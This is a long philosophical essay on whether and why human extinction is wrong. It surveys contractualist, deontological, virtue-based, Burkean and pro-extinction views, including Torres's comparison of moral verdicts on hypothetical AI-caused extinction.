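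*On the Wrongness of Human Extinction* (Beard and Kaczmarek 2019) broadly accepts Finneron-Burns's account of why extinction is wrong, but denies that contractualists have to ignore possible people. The difficulty is giving possible people some claim without giving them too much. If we treat never existing as equivalent to living a life that is neither good nor bad, a possible person who misses out on a happy life has as strong a complaint as a living person whose happiness we destroy. But nearly everything we do affects who meets whom and which children they have, so whatever principle we followed, somebody who never came into existence could reject it.

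In his last paper, Parfit thought that coming into existence can be *good for* a person without being *better for* them than never existing. If a couple have a daughter and she is happy, her life is good for her. If they don't have her, that isn't worse for her, because there is no "her". Beard and Kaczmarek think that by not having her, the couple still fail to do something that would have been good for her, and that this can give her a claim.

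They support this with the opposite case. Most people think that creating a child would wrong her if we knew her life would be full of agony. So an act can wrong someone by bringing them into existence, and the fact that a benefit comes from being brought into existence is not in itself a reason to ignore it.

This reply shows a similarity between the two cases, but they still differ in the way that matters most to a contractualist. The child in agony exists and can complain. If the couple have the happy daughter, she has nothing to complain about, and if they don't, nobody is there to complain. Beard and Kaczmarek base the daughter's claim on the outcome in which she exists, but in that outcome her parents have already given her what she could claim. They concede that their arguments could not force contractualists to change their minds, and that denying claims to possible people is a legitimate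 position. Finneron-Burns made a similar criticism in *Human Extinction and Moral Worthwhileness* (2021), a reply to their related article on obligations to the past. She argued that they had merely assumed that the benefits of coming into existence are real and important.

Even if Beard and Kaczmarek are right, the practical effect may be small. They suggest that the claims of living people could take priority, so that even a huge benefit to a possible person need not outweigh a smaller benefit to someone alive. Contractualists also refuse to add claims together. The 10<sup>16</sup> people of Bostrom's estimate would then have 10<sup>16</sup> separate weak claims, and one person with malaria could have a stronger claim than any of them. (Johann Frick, another contractualist, bases the wrongness of extinction on the value of humanity itself, which is a quite different approach.)

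### Killing everyone and failing to save everyone

Kantians have a more direct argument that killing is wrong. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant says that we must always treat humanity, in ourselves and in others, as an end and never merely as a means. Someone who kills billions of people to gain power, or risks their lives for profit, plainly violates this requirement.

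Kant also distinguishes perfect duties from imperfect ones. A perfect duty, such as the duty not to make a promise you intend to break, allows no exceptions for your preferences. An imperfect duty, such as the duty to help people in need, requires you to take other people's good seriously but leaves you room to decide whom to help, when and how much. Nobody can help everyone, whereas we can all refrain from interfering with one another at the same time.

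For most individuals, preventing extinction looks like an imperfect duty. A surgeon who gives nothing to asteroid detection has not failed in her duty if she spends her life helping people in other ways. Governments may have a stricter duty, because they have taken on the job of protecting their citizens. But even for governments, some Kantians would put justice before survival. In the *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), Kant rejects a proposal to spare condemned criminals who agree to dangerous medical experiments, saying that if justice perishes, human life on earth no longer has any value.

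Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the best-known modern defence of a rights-based view, treats rights as "side constraints" on what people may do in pursuit of any goal. You may not violate one person's rights even to prevent five similar violations. In a footnote, Nozick leaves open whether rights may be violated to avert "catastrophic moral horror". He also thinks that a legitimate state may do little more than protect people against force, theft and fraud. Such a state may tax people to stop terrorists from releasing a pathogen. On a strict reading, it may not tax them to deflect an asteroid, because an asteroid violates nobody's rights. Most people who believe in rights would reject that conclusion, but it shows that a moral theory can include a strong right not to be killed without including a duty to pay for everyone's survival.

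The gap comes from the distinction between doing and allowing harm. Charlotte Unruh's *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences* (2023) describes this constraint as the view that, other things being equal, there is stronger reason against doing harm than against merely allowing it. The essay *Deontology, the Paralysis Argument, and altruistic longtermism* illustrates the distinction with a standard pair of examples. It seems wrong to take one person's organs to save three others, but permissible to let one person drown to save three, even though one person dies and three live in both cases.

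The distinction between doing and allowing harm also applies when everyone's life is at stake. A scientist who deliberately releases a lethal virus kills eight billion people. A voter who opposes funding for a vaccine laboratory may allow the same eight billion deaths, but nobody would call her a mass murderer. Some cases fall in between, such as when a virus escapes from a laboratory and the staff can still contain it. *Letting Climate Change* calls this "letting oneself do harm" and argues that we should treat it as an unusual kind of allowing, in which the agent's own part in the harm carries extra moral weight. On this view, the staff have a much stronger duty to act than a passer-by who could help by making the same sacrifice.

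Duty-based theories can also condemn imposing a risk, even if nothing goes wrong. They cannot forbid every risk, since that would rule out driving, but exposing eight billion people to a 1% chance of death without their consent is a serious wrong on almost any view that takes rights seriously. A rights theorist may be stricter about this than a consequentialist who counts only living people. In Bostrom's calculation, launching superintelligence can raise average life expectancy even when it is very likely to kill everyone. A rights theorist would point out that many people have not agreed to the gamble and would rather live out an ordinary life.

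Most deontologists think moral constraints can be overridden when the stakes are high enough. According to the essay on altruistic longtermism, they would permit killing one person to save billions. A government might therefore be permitted to quarantine a city by force to stop a pandemic that could end humanity. But permission to act drastically in an emergency does not imply that every government must spend its next billion on preventing such emergencies.

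A much more demanding duty might follow from the constraint against doing harm. In *The Paralysis Argument* (2021), Mogensen and MacAskill point out that everyday actions have enormous unforeseeable effects. A drive to the shops delays other drivers, which changes when couples conceive and so which children are born. Those children will harm some people and help others. Suppose a drive eventually leads to ten harms and ten equally large benefits. If a harm you cause counts twice as much as a benefit, the drive scores −20 + 10 = −10, while staying at home scores 0. The same reasoning applies to nearly everything people do, so on this argument they should do as little as possible.

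Mogensen and MacAskill think this conclusion is absurd. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary*, they propose that deontologists can avoid it by doing enough to improve the long-run future. A deontologist who accepted this proposal would have strong reasons to care about the distant future. But many would reject an earlier step in the argument and deny that a driver *does* harm when a stranger's great-grandchild commits a crime. The proposal also supports a duty to improve the long-run future in general, and preventing extinction is only one way to do that.

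### Small chances for very many people

Even if future people have claims on us as strong as anyone else's, those claims may still lose to the claims of people alive now, because most of what we can do for the distant future is very unlikely to work. Curran (2025) makes this argument in *Longtermism and aggregation* with the case of Arthur, a philanthropist. Arthur can either pay for treatment that will almost certainly save ten people who would otherwise die, or fund AI security research for a country of 100 million people, all of whom face a one-in-a-million risk of dying in the same AI catastrophe. The research would halve that risk, which saves 50 lives in expectation.

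A consequentialist who maximizes the expected number of lives saved would fund the research. For someone who doesn't add complaints together, the answer depends on how the complaints are described. *Ex ante*, or before the event, the research would lower each citizen's chance of death by one in two million, while treatment would make each patient almost certain to survive. If Arthur compares people one by one, he has to treat the patients.

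*Ex post*, one looks instead at the people who will actually die, whoever they turn out to be. If the citizens faced separate risks, as with a rare disease, Arthur could expect the research to save about 50 people, whose complaints would be as strong as those of the ten patients. But with the AI risk, either all 100 million die or nobody does, so there is no likely outcome in which 50 people die because Arthur chose the patients. Curran therefore counts 100 million possible deaths and discounts the complaint about each to one two-millionth of its full strength, which means the patients again take priority.

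Some philosophers allow harms to different people to be added up, but only if each harm is serious enough to be relevant to the harm it is weighed against. They think it is right to save ten people from quadriplegia rather than one from death, because quadriplegia is relevant to death, while a headache is not. Curran tests whether a tiny risk of death is relevant to a near-certain death by imagining Harry, who sees a child choking across a road. Crossing carries a tiny risk that a car will kill him, but he would be wrong to stay where he is. Curran concludes that a tiny risk is not relevant, and that 100 million of them cannot outweigh even one of Arthur's patients.

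Curran's critics can suggest deciding which harms are relevant before discounting for probability. A citizen's death is clearly relevant to a patient's death, so Arthur could add up the 100 million deaths, discount them, and get 50. Curran replies with the example of a flight path that would save a great many passengers time but create a tiny risk of a plane falling on the only inhabitant of an island. If relevance were decided first, no amount of lost time could be relevant to a death, so the airline could never use the route, however small the risk.

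*If Contractualism, Then AMF* similarly concludes that contractualism favors donating to the Against Malaria Foundation (AMF). Any particular future person has only a tiny chance of existing, and so only a tiny claim to help, whereas we can be confident that AMF's bed nets greatly help some of the world's poorest people.

But the same reasoning seems to rule out sensible precautions. Curran raises this problem herself in *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*. A volcano has a 0.05% chance of erupting and killing a city's ten million people. The government can remove the danger, which saves 5,000 lives in expectation, or it can pay to treat Donald, who is dying in another city. The reasoning above requires it to treat Donald. Curran agrees that this conclusion is hard to accept and offers two ways to avoid it.

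The first is to judge whole programmes. A government that protects many cities against many disasters can be nearly certain of saving somebody eventually, even though each project will probably prove unnecessary. She thinks this won't justify projects aimed at the far future, because their chances of success are so small that no practical number of them would make success likely. She also objects that a programme with a 70% chance of saving lives seems well worth having, yet a complaint discounted by 30% is weaker than Donald's. Her other objection is that a useless project could gain approval by joining a successful programme.

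Second, she suggests that low probabilities have different causes. An evacuation plan may never be used, but it will work if the volcano erupts, and an eruption becomes likely over a long enough period. Far-future projects may not work at all, and waiting longer does not remove that doubt.

This second suggestion is more promising, but it also applies to some work on existential risk. Good protective equipment will work if a deadly pandemic comes, just as an evacuation plan will. The contrast is between reliable and speculative precautions, and projects to prevent extinction can be either. Curran makes the same point when she answers the objection that some existential risks are high. She replies that the complaints are weaker because we can reduce the risk so little.

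A large enough reduction in risk can reverse the answer. Shulman and Thornley's package of precautions would save at least 181,500 American lives in expectation, or about one for every 1,800 people in the country. Most people would probably still tell Harry to cross the road at a one-in-1,800 risk of death, so saving a few dying patients might take priority over even this package. But suppose a treaty would lower everyone's chance of dying in an AI catastrophe by five percentage points. Harry would surely be permitted to refuse to cross at a one-in-20 risk of death. The complaints of eight billion people then become relevant, and on a view that allows limited adding up, they easily outweigh those of the patients. Only someone who judges complaints by each person's chances and never adds them up could still prefer to save the patients.

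Mogensen thinks nobody should take that last position seriously. It would require us to treat one dying person rather than vaccinate a whole population, even if the vaccine would save millions. Curran's *ex post* method avoids this result, because the people who would catch the disease face separate risks and some of them would certainly die. But it gives opposite answers about two dangers that threaten each person equally. Someone might reasonably accept less protection because their own risk is lower, but it is hard to see why they should accept less because everyone else would die with them. Curran replies that what matters is what we can reasonably expect to happen, and therefore what we can say to the people we leave to die. She also admits that there may be no consistent theory that always requires us to save someone like Jones and also permits us to guard against catastrophes.

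### Do high stakes create a duty?

Mogensen (2021), in *Moral demands and the far future*, argues that utilitarianism seems to let obligations to the long-term future override any obligation to help people who are badly off today. Greaves and MacAskill want to reach a similar conclusion without assuming utilitarianism. They claim that when the stakes are very high, no serious constraint applies, and the personal sacrifice is comparatively small, people ought to choose an option close to the best. Since the future could be so large, the stakes are nearly always high.

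*Staking Our Future* uses Jones to argue against this. If enough people are watching, their enjoyment adds up to more value than an hour of Jones's pain, yet the station ought to free him. Someone might object that mild enjoyment can never add up to that much. Mogensen answers with a chain of comparisons. Relieving a large group of people of pain slightly milder than Jones's would be better than relieving Jones. Sparing a much larger group something slightly milder again would be better still, and so on, until the benefit is sparing a vast number of football fans some annoyance. If each step is an improvement, sparing the fans is better than relieving Jones.

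If duties could be linked in this way, the same chain would show that we *ought* to leave Jones where he is. Mogensen thinks they can't, and borrows an example from Frances Kamm. You ought to divert a runaway train from five people onto one. You ought to let the train hit the five rather than push that one person into its path, which would stop it but leave the person pushed with a life barely worth living. It does not follow that you ought to divert the train and kill that person rather than push them, because being pushed is better for them than dying.

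Jones's case concerns trivial benefits, but Mogensen thinks the more important obstacle to a duty towards the long-term future is that our choices affect who will exist. He imagines Hiroko, who will have a blind child if she conceives now, or a different, sighted child if she waits a year. He assumes that blindness would make the child's life somewhat worse and that it would be better to wait, but he doubts that she is obliged to. It is permissible for her to have a blind child rather than none, and to have no child rather than a sighted one, so anyone who thinks she is obliged to wait needs to explain why it is impermissible to have a blind child rather than a sighted one.

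Mogensen's own explanation is that a reason can *justify* an act that would otherwise be wrong, or *require* an act that would otherwise be optional. Suppose you have promised to meet a friend for lunch, but you could save a stranger at great risk to yourself. The chance to save the stranger justifies breaking your promise, but it doesn't require you to attempt the rescue, even if you would otherwise spend the afternoon playing video games. Your promise does require you to stop playing and meet your friend. On what Mogensen calls the Non-Requiring View, the happiness of people we could bring into existence can justify an act but never require one.

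Mogensen uses this view to discuss improvements in future people's average wellbeing, but it clearly applies to extinction too. A government could justify an expensive asteroid defence by pointing to the billions of people who might live because of it. If it cancelled the project, the possibility of those lives would not oblige it to reverse the decision, though it could still have a duty to people alive today to do so.

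The philosopher Richard Chappell defends Greaves and MacAskill's principle in *In defense of stakes sensitivity*. He mainly responds to Unruh, who argues that the duty to help others is inherently limited and leaves people free to choose which causes to support. Chappell thinks it would be indecent to refuse to press a button that sends a robot lifeguard to a drowning person because one is committed to promoting music. If a second button supported the arts and only one button could work, some people might think it permissible to choose the arts over one life. But if the first button would prevent a genocide, Chappell thinks choosing the arts would again be indecent.

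Chappell is right about these cases, but a contractualist can agree with him without adding anything up, since every victim of the genocide has a far stronger complaint than any music lover. The cases do not settle what we owe to people who may never exist, or what to do about tiny changes in risk. He also argues, more broadly, that duty is only a minimum, and that good people with money to give will ask what they have most reason to do, even if nobody could blame them for doing something else. A commenter on the post objects that Mogensen might deny that reasons for action add up the way value does. Chappell finds it incoherent to say that you ought to do something while hoping you don't. A contractualist could answer that the station's manager may regret the lost enjoyment and still be right to free Jones.

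Other duty-based philosophers give future people a larger role. Floris (2026) argues that distant future people already have moral status as "expected persons", meaning people who are sufficiently likely to exist. Floris thinks this fits MacAskill's more moderate claim that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. This position gives future people a substantial claim without making their numbers decisive.

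Duty-based theories therefore give far firmer support to the claim that causing extinction is wrong than to any claim about the priority of preventing it. The exception is a peaceful, voluntary extinction, which Finneron-Burns's contractualist has no clear reason to condemn. Most of these theories also support some duty to prevent extinction, which is stricter for governments and for anyone who created the danger. Prevention can outrank most other aims when an action would greatly reduce the risk to people alive now, at least if the theory allows limited adding up of different people's claims. None of the theories gives prevention lexical priority. Some give absolute precedence to a person in Jones's position or to the right not to be used for other people's benefit, and either could block a project to save humanity.

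## What do virtue and inherited civilization add?

For consequentialists and contractualists, extinction is bad mainly because people would die or never be born. Many others would regret humanity's end because it would show bad character, or because it would throw away what earlier generations built. If they are right, extinction could be wrong even if everyone peacefully decided not to have children, a case that contractualists find hard to condemn.

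### Can humanity be reckless?

Ord compares humanity to an adolescent whose power is growing faster than its wisdom. He develops the idea in a passage of *The Precipice* that *Civilizational Virtue, Civilizational Autonomy, and Existential Risks* (Sandberg, 2025) quotes. Ord treats humanity as a single agent, made up of all of us over all time, and asks whether its dispositions help it to flourish. Those that help, such as patience and prudence, are civilizational virtues, and those that get in the way are vices.

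On this view, humanity can be at fault even if nothing goes wrong. Suppose two civilizations both survive a century with nuclear weapons, one because it builds reliable safeguards and the other by luck, with no safeguards at all. They end up equally well off, but only the first was prudent. Ord leaves open whether such virtues matter in themselves or are just useful for diagnosing humanity's weaknesses. If they are useful only for diagnosis, they add no new reason to prevent extinction, though they may explain why people neglect the reasons they already have.

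It is also doubtful that humanity can have a character. In an article for the World Economic Forum (2020), Ord admits that humanity is not a coherent agent, since people disagree deeply and compete, but he replies that this is true of all collective agents. Companies and states are divided too, but they have boards, courts and parliaments that can settle disagreements and enforce the decisions, while humanity has very few such institutions.

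Philosophers disagree about what makes a group virtuous. On the account Sandberg takes from Miranda Fricker, the members must commit themselves together to a good end because it is good, and reliably achieve it. Beggs thinks steady good behaviour is enough, even if no member deserves credit for it. A market that makes everyone richer while each trader thinks only of profit is virtuous for Beggs but not for Fricker. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, arguably meets both standards.

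Some individual virtues don't carry over to a civilization. Sandberg thinks a civilization probably feels no pleasure or pain, so it cannot be temperate, and with no other civilizations around it cannot be friendly or modest. Honesty and intellectual humility carry over much better, because scientific institutions can correct the biases of individual scientists. Patience carries over but changes. A patient person gives up something now to have more later, but in a patient civilization, living people may have to leave coal in the ground for descendants they will never meet. For the living, this is closer to generosity than to patience.

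Sandberg concludes that a civilization could be virtuous in principle, but he doubts that humanity now has enough control over its collective actions to count as autonomous. This weakens Ord's charge of recklessness, because recklessness requires some ability to do otherwise. The charge better fits governments and companies, which can decide whether to take a risk.

Individuals can also have virtues that give them reasons to protect the future, such as gratitude to past generations and compassion for later ones. Jonathan Schell, writing about nuclear war in 1982, appealed to a love like that of parents, extended to future generations and all life. These arguments don't require humanity to be an agent. But a compassionate person will also be moved by people who are suffering now, and compassion alone does not tell her how to divide her money between them and the future.

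Virtues are not quantities to maximize, either. Aristotle places courage between cowardice and rashness, and someone who never leaves the house for fear of traffic is too cautious to be prudent. Sandberg similarly writes that a civilization that knows it will end can choose which risks are worth reducing and which it has to accept. He also warns that a world government might be very good at reducing risk and still be profoundly unvirtuous. Virtue ethics can therefore condemn indifference to extinction, but it is a poor basis for giving prevention lexical priority.

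### What do the living owe the dead?

Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century politician and critic of the French Revolution, offers a reason that does not depend on humanity's character. The Rabbi Sacks Legacy's *Meaning as Moral Identity* reproduces a passage in which Jonathan Sacks quotes Burke's view of society as a partnership among the living, the dead and people not yet born. Sacks takes this to mean that people are born into a particular community, with a duty of loyalty to its past and a responsibility for its future. The living hold their laws, arts and institutions in trust, and a generation that let everything end would break that trust.

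Ord extends Burke's partnership from a society to the whole species. This changes the partnership, because a Burkean inherits what a particular community has handed down. If humanity survives but forgets all of that inheritance, the community's partnership has failed.

Burke's followers also tend to distrust grand plans for the future. The essay *burkean longtermism* points out that a medieval person who cared about the long term might have concluded that they should spread fundamentalist Christianity by violence. It recommends supporting forces that have done good over long periods, such as economic growth, and guarding against ancient threats such as war, plague and tyranny. A Burkean can easily worry about an engineered pandemic, because it is a new version of an old danger. But a takeover by superintelligent AI has no precedent, so a Burkean can learn much less from history about how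 to prevent it.

Robert Adams's idea of a shared human project covers the future as well as the past. In the passage Bostrom quotes, Adams includes the search for knowledge, the hope of a more just and peaceful society, the lives of our children and grandchildren, and particular cultural traditions "in all their accidental historic and ethnic diversity". He offers this project as a better basis for ethics than adding or averaging wellbeing. He thinks the shape of human history matters beyond how well people are doing at a given time, just as the shape of a person's life matters beyond any single experience in it.

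But the "some loyalty" that Adams thinks we owe this project has limits. A loyal friend will make large sacrifices without giving up everything else she cares about. Since justice is part of the project, a government that abandoned it to make survival slightly more likely would also damage what it was trying to protect.

Patrick Kaczmarek and Simon Beard turn the debt to the past into a stricter argument in *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past* (2020). Fanciullo (2024), in *Why prevent human extinction?*, quotes its central passage, which one can set out as follows:

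1. Past people made grave sacrifices for the benefit of future generations and the long-term future of the species.
2. Those sacrifices will be worthwhile only if future generations exist and have lives worth living.
3. We would wrong the people who made the sacrifices if we failed to make sure of this.
4. So we would wrong them by failing to ensure that humanity continues.

An advantage of this argument is that the people wronged are real, so it does not have to give claims to people who may never exist. But few people have made sacrifices for the long-term future of the species. Most made them for their children, their country or their faith. The claim that sacrifices are worthwhile *only* if humanity continues is also too strong. A soldier who died in 1944 to free France helped give several generations a better life, and humanity's extinction in 2200 would not undo that.

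The duty also covers more than survival. Some people gave their lives to end slavery or to win the vote, and a future in which humanity survived under a slave-owning dictatorship would betray them too. Others died for causes that nobody should continue, so the living have to judge which sacrifices deserve to be honoured. The size of the debt depends on what past people gave up, not on whether the future could hold 10<sup>11</sup> or 10<sup>16</sup> people.

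### Scheffler's doomsday

Samuel Scheffler argues in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013) that humanity's survival matters to us much more than we usually realize. By "the afterlife" he means the life of other people after our own deaths. He asks you to imagine living a normal lifespan, knowing that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after you die. Your own life would be no shorter, but Scheffler expects that you would be dismayed and that many of your activities would come to seem pointless. A cancer researcher whose work might lead to a treatment in fifty years would have an obvious reason to stop. Scheffler thinks much else would also seem less worthwhile, perhaps even simple pleasures.

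The asteroid also kills the people you love, so Scheffler adds a second case from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which everyone is infertile and no child has been born for more than 25 years. Nobody will die early, but people still fall into despair. Yet we already know that everyone now alive will eventually die, and we don't treat that as a crisis. Scheffler concludes that, in one specific sense, the existence of future strangers matters more to us than our own survival, because without them we would find it harder to value anything else.

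Scheffler thinks our projects are worth doing only if humanity actually has a future, not merely if we believe it does. Suppose that doomsday is coming, and an all-powerful being offers either to prevent it or to give us a drug that makes us believe, falsely, that humanity will go on. Our projects would feel worthwhile either way, but Scheffler assumes that we would not think the two offers equally good, because we want our projects to be worth doing.

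Susan Wolf and Harry Frankfurt, whose replies appear in the same book, point out that this gives each of us a self-regarding reason to want humanity to continue. Mark Johnston adds in his Boston Review review that this may be a reason to want only a few more generations. If my projects need no more than that, I could accept a later catastrophe. Johnston also doubts that future strangers matter *more* to us than our friends. We could not value anything without oxygen either, but it would be odd to say we care about oxygen more than about the people we love.

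Johnston's most serious objection is based on the fact that humanity will eventually end whatever we do. If a life can have value only when later lives have value too, then the last generation's lives have none, so neither do their parents' lives, and so on back to the first humans. Johnston compares this to a Ponzi scheme, in which each investor's return depends on somebody joining later. He thinks we can escape the conclusion because much of what is good in life, including friendship, music and helping people in distress, does not depend on the future.

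Scheffler can avoid this problem with a smaller concession by saying that our projects need humanity to go on for a substantial time, but not forever. If they need 300 years, his argument gives us a strong reason to prevent an extinction in 2100 but very little reason to care whether humanity lasts another thousand years or another billion.

### Valuing humanity for its own sake

Johann Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, contrasts two reasons for wanting humanity to survive. One is that we should increase the number of happy lives ever lived. The other, which he develops, is that humanity has *final value*, meaning that it is valuable for its own sake and not just because it is useful to someone. This second reason does not depend on anyone's projects. Frick compares humanity to great works of art, natural wonders and cultures. In his view, humanity is special because of its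 capacity for language and rational thought, its responsiveness to moral reasons, its art and science, and its sense of history.

The right response to something with final value is often to protect it rather than make more of it. We have good reason to preserve the Great Sphinx of Giza, but no reason to build more sphinxes like it. Frick thinks that we should likewise keep humanity going without trying to make it as numerous as possible. He can therefore hold that adding happy people does not in itself make the world better, and still object to a peaceful, childless extinction.

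Finneron-Burns replies in *‘Humanity’* that humanity is more like a forest than like the Sphinx. Individual trees die, so preserving a forest means planting new ones. Preserving humanity likewise requires new people, and Frick would have to explain how many. This is a fair demand, but it doesn't commit him to maximizing, since a forester can replace dying trees without wanting the forest to cover the continent.

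In *A good exit*, Handfield denies that a species gains anything just by lasting longer. He imagines two histories of humanity that contain the same number of equally good lives. In one, a population the size of New York's lasts a fairly short time, and in the other, a population the size of Swindon's lasts much longer. He sees no reason to prefer the second. Someone who values humanity as Frick does will probably disagree, but it is hard to think of an argument that would persuade either of them.

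Finneron-Burns asks what exactly people like Frick want to preserve, and uses several cases to test the usual answers:

- **Last Man Standing.** A catastrophe leaves perhaps one man and one woman, who can barely keep themselves alive and will never rebuild.
- **The Stupid Virus.** A virus takes away everyone's ability to reason, but *Homo sapiens* lives on.
- **Hell on Earth.** Humans survive, but every life is wretched.
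- **Uploads.** Machines that carry copies of human minds replace us, and they flourish.

She concludes that humanity consists of human bodies together with reason, culture and flourishing, so humanity has ended in all four cases. Bostrom's broad definition would include the machines, and so would Ord's, which covers any new kinds of moral agents we create. The philosopher Derek Shiller goes further and argues that we should engineer our own extinction if artificial minds would live much better lives. Drawing on Bernard Williams, Finneron-Burns answers that it may not matter from the point of view of the universe who does the thinking and flourishing, but it can matter *to us* that humans do.

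Because of this disagreement, two people who both promise to prevent humanity's extinction can take opposite sides on a proposal to replace humans with happier machines. Finneron-Burns also notes that, on her definition, the good of humanity can conflict with the good of the people in it, for example if preventing climate catastrophe required cuts in living standards that caused real suffering. She is not sure which should take priority.

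### How much is humanity worth?

Fanciullo thinks that nobody who believes in such additional values can give a good answer to questions like this. He is objecting to Frick, to Kaczmarek and Beard, and to Scheffler's later suggestion that humanity's own value gives us reasons to continue it. He starts with a choice between extinction and an endless future in which every life is miserable. They should all prefer extinction, so humanity's additional value must have a limit.

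He then imagines a future in which all lives are barely worth living, which is presumably better than extinction, and one in which all lives are barely *not* worth living, which is presumably worse. Changing one life at a time can turn the better future into the worse one. If only welfare matters, survival stops being better than extinction when the good and bad lives exactly balance. If humanity has value of its own, that point should come somewhat later, but it is unclear where.

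Suppose a million future people will each have a life worth either +1 or −1, and humanity's existence is worth another 1,000. If half of the lives are good, survival is better than extinction by 1,000. Each good life that turns bad lowers the total by 2, so 500 such changes would make survival and extinction equally good. If humanity's existence were worth 10, five changes would be enough. Frick's account gives no reason to choose 1,000 rather than 10 or 100,000. Fanciullo says that we hardly need the additional value if it is only large enough to break ties, and that any larger figure is arbitrary.

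One could reply that the two outcomes cannot be compared so precisely. Neither Einstein nor Bach was the greater genius, and one more good paper by Einstein would not have changed that. The same may be true of survival and extinction over a wide range of cases. Fanciullo answers that the range must end somewhere, and that its endpoint will be just as arbitrary.

The objection proves less than it seems to, because almost anyone who cares about more than one thing faces the same problem. I cannot say exactly how many minor headaches would justify breaking a promise, but promises still matter. Fanciullo concedes that he has not shown the additional values to be unreal, and that we may simply be unable to know their true weight. That is still a serious problem for a committee with a limited budget, which may agree that humanity has value for its own sake and have no idea how many malaria nets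 to give up for it.

### Whose reasons are they?

Handfield accepts that extinction would be bad, but thinks the main reasons for delaying it belong to particular generations. Extinction is certain eventually, because the Sun will swell up in about five billion years and the rest of the universe will later become uninhabitable. We can only delay it, so some generation will see its projects cut short.

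He sets this out in a simple model. If there are *n* generations in all, the wellbeing of generation *i* is

*w<sub>i</sub>*(*n*) = *p<sub>i</sub>* + *s<sub>i</sub>*(*n*),

where *p* stands for the goods that people produce and enjoy within their own generation, and *s* for the goods they share with later ones. Shared goods might include just institutions that our descendants keep up, or artistic traditions that they continue. Suppose that a generation's own goods are worth 50, and that its projects will add 30 if another generation takes them over. Having successors then raises its wellbeing from 50 to 80. This is a strong reason to delay extinction, but Handfield calls it *partial* because it depends on that generation's own attachments.

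Partial reasons can conflict with impartial ones. If the world had become so harsh that the successors' lives would be worth −40 each, the older generation would still gain by having children, although it would be better overall if those children never existed. Handfield thinks such a conflict is almost certain if humanity lasts long enough. But it arises only when *all* later generations face terrible conditions, so it gives us no reason to welcome extinction now.

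His argument can even strengthen the case for acting today. If Ord's estimate of the danger from AI is roughly right, many people now alive may belong to one of the last generations whose projects can be saved. The partial reasons then apply to them with full force, although the same reasons give almost no support for acting against a danger that will arise in 10,000 years.

Handfield also considers whether the things people leave behind would matter with no one left to enjoy them. Suppose a meteorite is about to kill everyone, but the contents of the Uffizi Gallery in Florence could survive for some time afterwards if one person first took a painful kick in the shins. He finds it very hard to believe that saving the paintings would be worth the kick. G. A. Cohen's conservatism offers more support for preserving a culture. It holds that we have a reason to keep the particular valuable things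 we have, even when we could replace them with better ones, though Cohen agrees that other reasons can outweigh this one.

### Large stakes without astronomical numbers

The committee from the first section shows how much these reasons matter. It can either lower the chance of extinction by one in 100 million or save 1,000 people for certain. Suppose a fourth member, Dora, agrees with Ana that the loss of future lives does not count, but agrees with Frick that humanity has value of its own. If she thinks humanity's survival is worth as much as another eight billion lives, she values the first programme at 80 + 80 = 160 lives and votes to save the 1,000. If she values humanity's survival at 100 billion lives, the first programme is worth 1,080 lives and she votes for it. She does not need to know in either case whether the future could hold 10<sup>16</sup> people or only a millionth as many.

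An account of civilizational virtue can still give weight to the number of future people. Sandberg mentions that a civilization's natural goal could be the total wellbeing of its inhabitants, in which case a prudent civilization would be more cautious the larger its future might be. But this argument would depend mostly on the total view. A longer future also gives Adams's project more room to develop, though an extra century of philosophy in the far future need not matter as much as whether philosophy survives at all.

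The same reasons count heavily against many losses short of extinction. On the total view, the death of a language matters only if it makes people's lives go worse. For Burke or Adams, it can be a serious loss in itself, even if the grandchildren of its last speakers are perfectly happy. Handfield thinks cultural extinction should worry us more than biological extinction, and that vicious injustices committed by our descendants may make our own lives less valuable. Johnston would find a future of Mafia families fighting across the galaxy at least as demoralizing as no future.

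Extinction would destroy every culture, but with roughly 7,000 languages spoken today, lowering the risk of extinction by one in 100 million saves only 0.00007 languages in expectation, while a good school programme might save a whole one. Anyone who wants to prevent extinction for the sake of humanity's inheritance therefore has reason to spend some of their money on schools, archives and honest courts. They also have reason to oppose the authoritarian world government that MacAskill and Assadi discuss, unless they think the added safety is worth the damage to what they want to preserve.

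## Which moral views do not condemn extinction?

Anyone who values humanity as Burke or Frick does will regret its end, even if it comes gently. But some philosophers think that only the dying would be bad, not the empty world afterwards, and a few think the empty world would be better than this one. Someone who gives these views any credence cannot say that every plausible moral theory condemns extinction, and has to decide how much these views should count.

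### Dying out and being gone

Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, separates the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct. Nearly everyone agrees that the process would be bad if it made people suffer or cut their lives short, but people disagree about the state. On an *equivalence view*, the state doesn't matter, so extinction is exactly as bad as the process. On a *further-loss view*, the state is bad too, because of everything that will then never exist. On a *pro-extinction view*, the state is better than humanity's continued existence.

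Ana, the committee member who counts only the deaths of living people, holds an equivalence view, as does Finneron-Burns's contractualist. Ben, who also counts the people who would never live, holds a further-loss view. Utilitarians can hold either view. Henry Sidgwick thought that a universal refusal to have children would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes", while Jan Narveson, who counts only effects on people who exist, saw nothing wrong with it.

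Torres imagines several ways in which a superintelligent AI might end humanity, and the verdicts differ more than one might expect:

| What the AI does | Equivalence view | Further-loss view | Pro-extinction view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuades everyone, by good arguments, not to have children | Nothing bad about it | Very bad | An improvement |
| Kills everyone with drones or engineered diseases | Terrible | Terrible, and usually worse for the lost future than for the deaths | Terrible while it happens, better once it is over |
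| Kills everyone instantly and painlessly | Terrible, unless death does not harm the person who dies | Very bad | For most, wrong because it cuts lives short, but better once it is over |

Torres holds a qualified equivalence view and is sceptical that AI will kill everyone, but still wants people to take measures against such catastrophes. The prospect of eight billion violent deaths is reason enough to do so. People who knew that nobody would survive might also suffer in a way that victims of smaller disasters do not, because they could not take comfort in life going on elsewhere. So an equivalence theorist can strongly support AI safety, but has no special reason to prefer it to preventing a disaster that would kill almost everyone.

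Mogensen mentions a consideration that leads many people away from equivalence views. Even if humanity survives, billions of people now alive will die, many of them horribly and before their time. The difference from extinction seems to be that other people will outlive them, and equivalence theorists give that no weight in itself. They can correctly reply that extinction would take decades of life from nearly everyone at once, which is much worse than ordinary mortality. But this doesn't explain why many people would still mind if the last generation all died in old age.

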